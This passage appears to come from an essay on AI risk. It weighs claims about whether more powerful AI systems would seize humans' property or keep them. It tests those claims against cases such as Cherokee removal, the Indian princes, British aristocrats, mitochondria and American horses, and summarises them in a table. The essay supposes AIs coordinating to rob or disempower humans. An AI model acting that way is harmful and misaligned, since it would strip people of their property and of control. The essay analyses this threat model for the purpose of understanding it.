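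Assadi is right that nobody could speak for all Aboriginal Tasmanians, since some bands were at war with each other, but the colonists had no one who could speak for all of them either. Arthur had little control over the frontier, and he complained that runaway convicts and stockmen kept wrecking his attempts to make peace. In the north-west, the manager of a large land company described himself as "both master and magistrate, party and judge". An Aboriginal leader who accepted terms therefore had no reason to expect thousands of armed colonists to keep them.

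This is a problem for Assadi's wider argument. He hopes that AIs will find it hard to agree to rob humans, but among the colonists it was peace that required coordination, because any stockman could start killing by himself.

British law did not help Aboriginal people either. Britain claimed the whole island under its law, so an Aboriginal person who defended a hunting ground was committing a crime, as *So That We Remember* explains. Yet the law denied Aboriginal people the rights that British subjects normally had.

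Colonists destroyed Aboriginal Tasmanian society and took nearly all its land, but the Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out. Assadi calls them "basically extinct", but Stevens (2017), in *'Me Write Myself'*, calls racial extinction a myth and shows that the exiles on Flinders Island saw themselves as a free people. In 1846 they petitioned Queen Victoria. Thousands of Tasmanians today identify as Aboriginal, many of them descendants of women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. One is the scholar Patsy Cameron, who traces her family to a clan of the north-east.

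### Cherokee removal

The Cherokees of the south-eastern United States were much closer to their neighbours in everything except numbers and military strength. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own script, and some owned plantations and slaves. They also shared a legal system with the United States, in that treaties guaranteed their land and they could bring cases to American courts.

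The Cherokee won their most important case in 1832, when the Supreme Court ruled that the laws of Georgia had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. The state was already giving Cherokee land away to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the homeland, over the objections of the elected Cherokee government, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of those who remained and sent them west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

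Assadi blames the removal on Jackson's racism and on the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks it was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other Indian nations learned they could not trust the United States and so fought harder. He also thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy would have been better. Jefferson wanted to teach the Indians more intensive farming so that they would need less land, and then acquire the rest.

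In the podcast interview with Filan, Assadi described this as a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left the Indians with about a tenth of their land. He called it economically rational, though not necessarily just. This weakens his claim that total expropriation was rare and seldom profitable, because by his own account taking most of the land would have been profitable. The claim may still be true, but only because taking nine tenths of a people's land does not count as total expropriation.

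Indian removal was expensive. Congress budgeted $500,000 for it, but the government spent about $75 million, according to *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a newspaper review of a book by the historian Claudio Saunt. Research reposted by the blogger profleroy (2018) puts the social cost of removing the Cherokees alone at about $9.24 million in 1838 dollars, of which American taxpayers paid some 40%. The largest cost to the Cherokees was uncompensated property.

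Despite these figures, removal may still have been rational for the people who wanted it. Others gained the land that the Cherokees lost, and the government could sell land it had cleared. A planter who got cotton land paid only a small part of what it cost to take it, and others paid the rest. Saunt argues in *Unworthy republic* that removal was a contested political choice, which Congress approved by a tiny margin with the help of southern slave owners.

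Saunt adds that Wall Street investors financed the expulsion, though they should have been alarmed by it if, as Assadi argues, seizing one group's property frightens other owners. White owners could see that the line ran between them and the Indians, so they had little reason to think the theft put their own property at risk. Grace's warning about obvious lines between groups fits this case better than Assadi's Alaska example does.

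The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, whose work Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarises, explain the later Indian wars differently from Assadi. They point to the standing army that the United States formed during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers and their local militias did most of the fighting over Indian land, which gave them a reason to prefer a peaceful deal. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but there were more battles than treaties over the next three decades. The removals and the army came within a few years of each other, so timing alone doesn't show whether lost trust or the standing army did more damage, and both may have mattered.

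Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that even when the government bought Indian land by treaty, it used its military strength to lower the price. Mohseni's bargaining model would predict this, because the threat of force worsened what the Indians could expect without a deal.

### Conquerors who needed the conquered

Most of Assadi's examples of restraint come from empires. When the Mongols conquered northern China, one faction wanted to turn it into pasture, but Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the khan, persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. After the conquest of Mexico, the Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family into nobles, which Assadi thinks made the country easier to run. In India, some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule.

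He is right about India, but his account is incomplete. When the British left in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two fifths of the territory. But in the decade before 1857, the British had annexed one state after another, sometimes on the pretext that a ruler had died without a natural heir. Then much of the Indian army in the north rebelled. Most of the important princes stayed loyal or neutral, and in 1858 the British crown promised to respect their rights and annex no more territory. The British had learned that they needed allies, since fewer than 200,000 of them were governing nearly 300 million people with an army that was mostly Indian.

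The princes' treaties gave them some protection, but Britain decided what the treaties meant. Hyderabad, which Assadi cites, had to hand over the administration of its rich cotton province of Berar in 1853 to pay for troops that the British commanded, though its ruler remained one of the richest men in the world.

The period after 1947 is a better test. Independent India had its own army, civil service and elected politicians, and could govern without the princes. It absorbed almost all the states within two years, sending troops into Hyderabad in 1948. The constitution promised the former rulers annual payments, but parliament amended it in 1971 to abolish them. The princes had lost much of their protection when the government stopped needing them, even though it was now run by their own countrymen. The new government was also a democracy, with reasons of principle to end hereditary rule,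 so dependence was not the only thing that had changed.

All these empires needed local people to collect taxes, grow food or keep order. The empires are good examples of Olson's bandit who stays and taxes, but their restraint towards useful subjects is weak evidence for Assadi's argument, which is about humans who produce nothing.

### Aristocrats whose usefulness ended

European aristocracies come closer to Assadi's case, because many kept their property after the economy stopped depending on them. Their history is evidence of what happens to owners who become unnecessary, and of whether they keep political power, which Kulveit doubts. But aristocrats were no less able than other people, so the comparison doesn't cover a gap in reasoning or force.

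In the mid-nineteenth century, landed families still dominated the British Parliament and drew large incomes from rent, but industry and finance were already growing much faster than farming. From the 1870s, cheap grain from overseas pushed rents down. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws, and in 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of its hereditary peers. Political power therefore followed economic power, as Kulveit would expect, but the shift took generations. Nobody seized the estates, though falling rents and inheritance taxes led many families to sell land. Others remain very rich today.

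Elsewhere, owners in a similar position lost everything. Russian peasants and the new Bolshevik government took the nobility's land without payment in 1917 and 1918, and Soviet occupiers broke up the large estates in eastern Germany in 1945. In Ireland, by contrast, the British government lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords, and from 1903 it added a bonus to persuade landlords to sell.

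The British case is the best historical support for Assadi's argument. A duke, a mill owner and a shopkeeper held their property under the same law, so a rule for confiscating unproductive wealth would also have threatened many people outside the aristocracy. Rich industrialists also blurred the line between the groups by buying estates, receiving titles and marrying into old families. But aristocrats began their decline with a veto over legislation, and they used it for decades. To repeat their experience, humans would need to start with similar power and be as hard to separate from AI as the aristocrats were from the industrialists.

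Russian landlords also shared a legal system with everyone else. It stopped protecting them when soldiers and officials no longer enforced it and peasants saw a chance to take the land they farmed. Shared law seems to have protected unnecessary owners only as long as enough powerful people had their own reasons to keep it.

### Mitochondria, livestock and horses

Biologists study unequal partners that no law governs, and Mohseni draws on their work to ask when a stronger partner keeps a weaker one. One answer is that it keeps a partner it can punish. Soybean plants house bacteria in their roots that supply them with nitrogen. The biologist Toby Kiers and her colleagues found that the plants reduce the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop providing nitrogen.

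Mitochondria, the structures that release most of the energy in animal cells, are the most durable example. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and they persist because the cell needs them. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus, which put the host in control. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes. Because mitochondria can't survive or multiply outside a cell, it is now hard to call them a separate party.

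*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, shows how such a partnership can end. It gets its energy without oxygen, so it did not need mitochondria for that. Related organisms still keep shrunken mitochondria for another essential job, assembling the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins contain. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that let them assemble these clusters elsewhere in the cell, and they lost the mitochondrion completely. The partnership had lasted more than a billion years, until the host could do without the mitochondrion's last essential service. This supports Mohseni's emphasis on independence, because a single task the host cannot do for itself may be enough to keep a partner.

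Domesticated animals survive in a different way. Mohseni cites the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who describes domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but farmers usually slaughter those they raise for meat at about six weeks. Cattle are just as secure as a species, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. If humans were in this position, their survival would be little evidence that they were well off or free.

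Railways replaced American horses on long journeys but created more work for them at either end. Cities still relied on them so heavily that when influenza spread among horses in 1872, transport in many cities nearly stopped. The number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million around 1915, and then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. Farmers had roughly 250,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.7 million in 1960, by which time only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

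Horses could still pull a plough in 1960, but their work had become worth less than it cost to keep them. Around 1915, feed for horses and mules took up about a quarter of American cropland, and a farmer with a tractor could use that land for something else. Smith makes an exception to his hopeful account of wages for this situation, in which people and machines compete for the same land or energy. Horses had no savings or land to live on, and they couldn't withhold their work when it still mattered. Their owners mostly bred fewer of them and sold many for slaughter.

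Their numbers later recovered. An industry survey in 2005 counted about 9 million horses in the United States, most of them for riding, showing and racing. The two counts are only roughly comparable because they used different methods, but people clearly keep millions of horses that the economy doesn't need. Soares uses horses to make the same point about care. People who cared about horses saved some of the population after most of it had gone, and they favoured the kinds they enjoy.

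### What best predicts the outcome

| Case | Where the weaker side was behind | Did the stronger side need it? | Shared law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Numbers, technology | Hardly | British law, without a subject's rights | Society destroyed, descendants survive |
| Cherokees | Numbers, force | No | Treaties and a court victory | Expelled from their land |
| Indian princes before 1947 | Military organisation, industry | Yes, to govern | Treaties that Britain interpreted | Kept land and titles, but not independence |
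| British aristocrats | Share of the economy, numbers | Less and less | Yes | Kept much property, lost power |
| Mitochondria | Control over genes | Yes | None | Survive under the host's control |
| Mitochondria of *Monocercomonoides* | Control over genes | No longer | None | Disappeared |
| US horses and mules | Reasoning, control over breeding | Until about 1915 | None | Fell by nearly 90%, then partly recovered |

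The size of the gap predicts the outcome of these cases poorly. The Cherokees were far closer to their neighbours in technology than the Tasmanians were to theirs, but still lost their homeland. Mitochondria have almost no control over their own future, yet nearly all animal cells contain them.

Dependence explains these outcomes better than the size of the gap does. The princes and the mitochondria lasted while the stronger side needed them, and horses declined when people stopped needing them. Yet being wanted or needed did not protect Aboriginal women or slaves, because colonists and slave owners could take what they wanted by force. But British aristocrats kept much of their wealth after they had stopped being useful. A party that can refuse is safer than one that is merely needed, and a party that nobody needs may still be safe if robbing it would threaten powerful people.

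Shared law by itself mattered less than Hanson and Assadi suggest. The US Supreme Court ruled in the Cherokees' favour, but the president would not enforce the ruling. Beliefs about who counted as a fellow owner help to explain why the same kind of legal claim protected a duke but not a Cherokee farmer. But Georgia's voters also wanted the land, and the historical record does not separate that motive from their belief that the Cherokees were inferior.

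Seven cases are too few to establish a general law, and these are not a fair sample. Assadi chose several of them to show that conquerors hold back, and Mohseni chose others to show that useless partners disappear. The possible causes also overlap. The Tasmanians had fewer people, simpler technology, little to offer and no legal rights, so their fate fits nearly every theory. European diseases also made conquest easier by killing many people in Tasmania and the Americas, and this has no obvious counterpart with AI.

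All the human cases also took place within one species. People on the stronger side could feel ashamed, as Arthur later said he did, and many Americans opposed Indian removal. Conquerors could marry into the families they conquered, and they needed the same air and food. Perhaps none of this would be true of an AI. But developers might also build an AI that cared about humans more reliably than Jackson's voters cared about the Cherokees, and no case from history or biology can show how likely that is.
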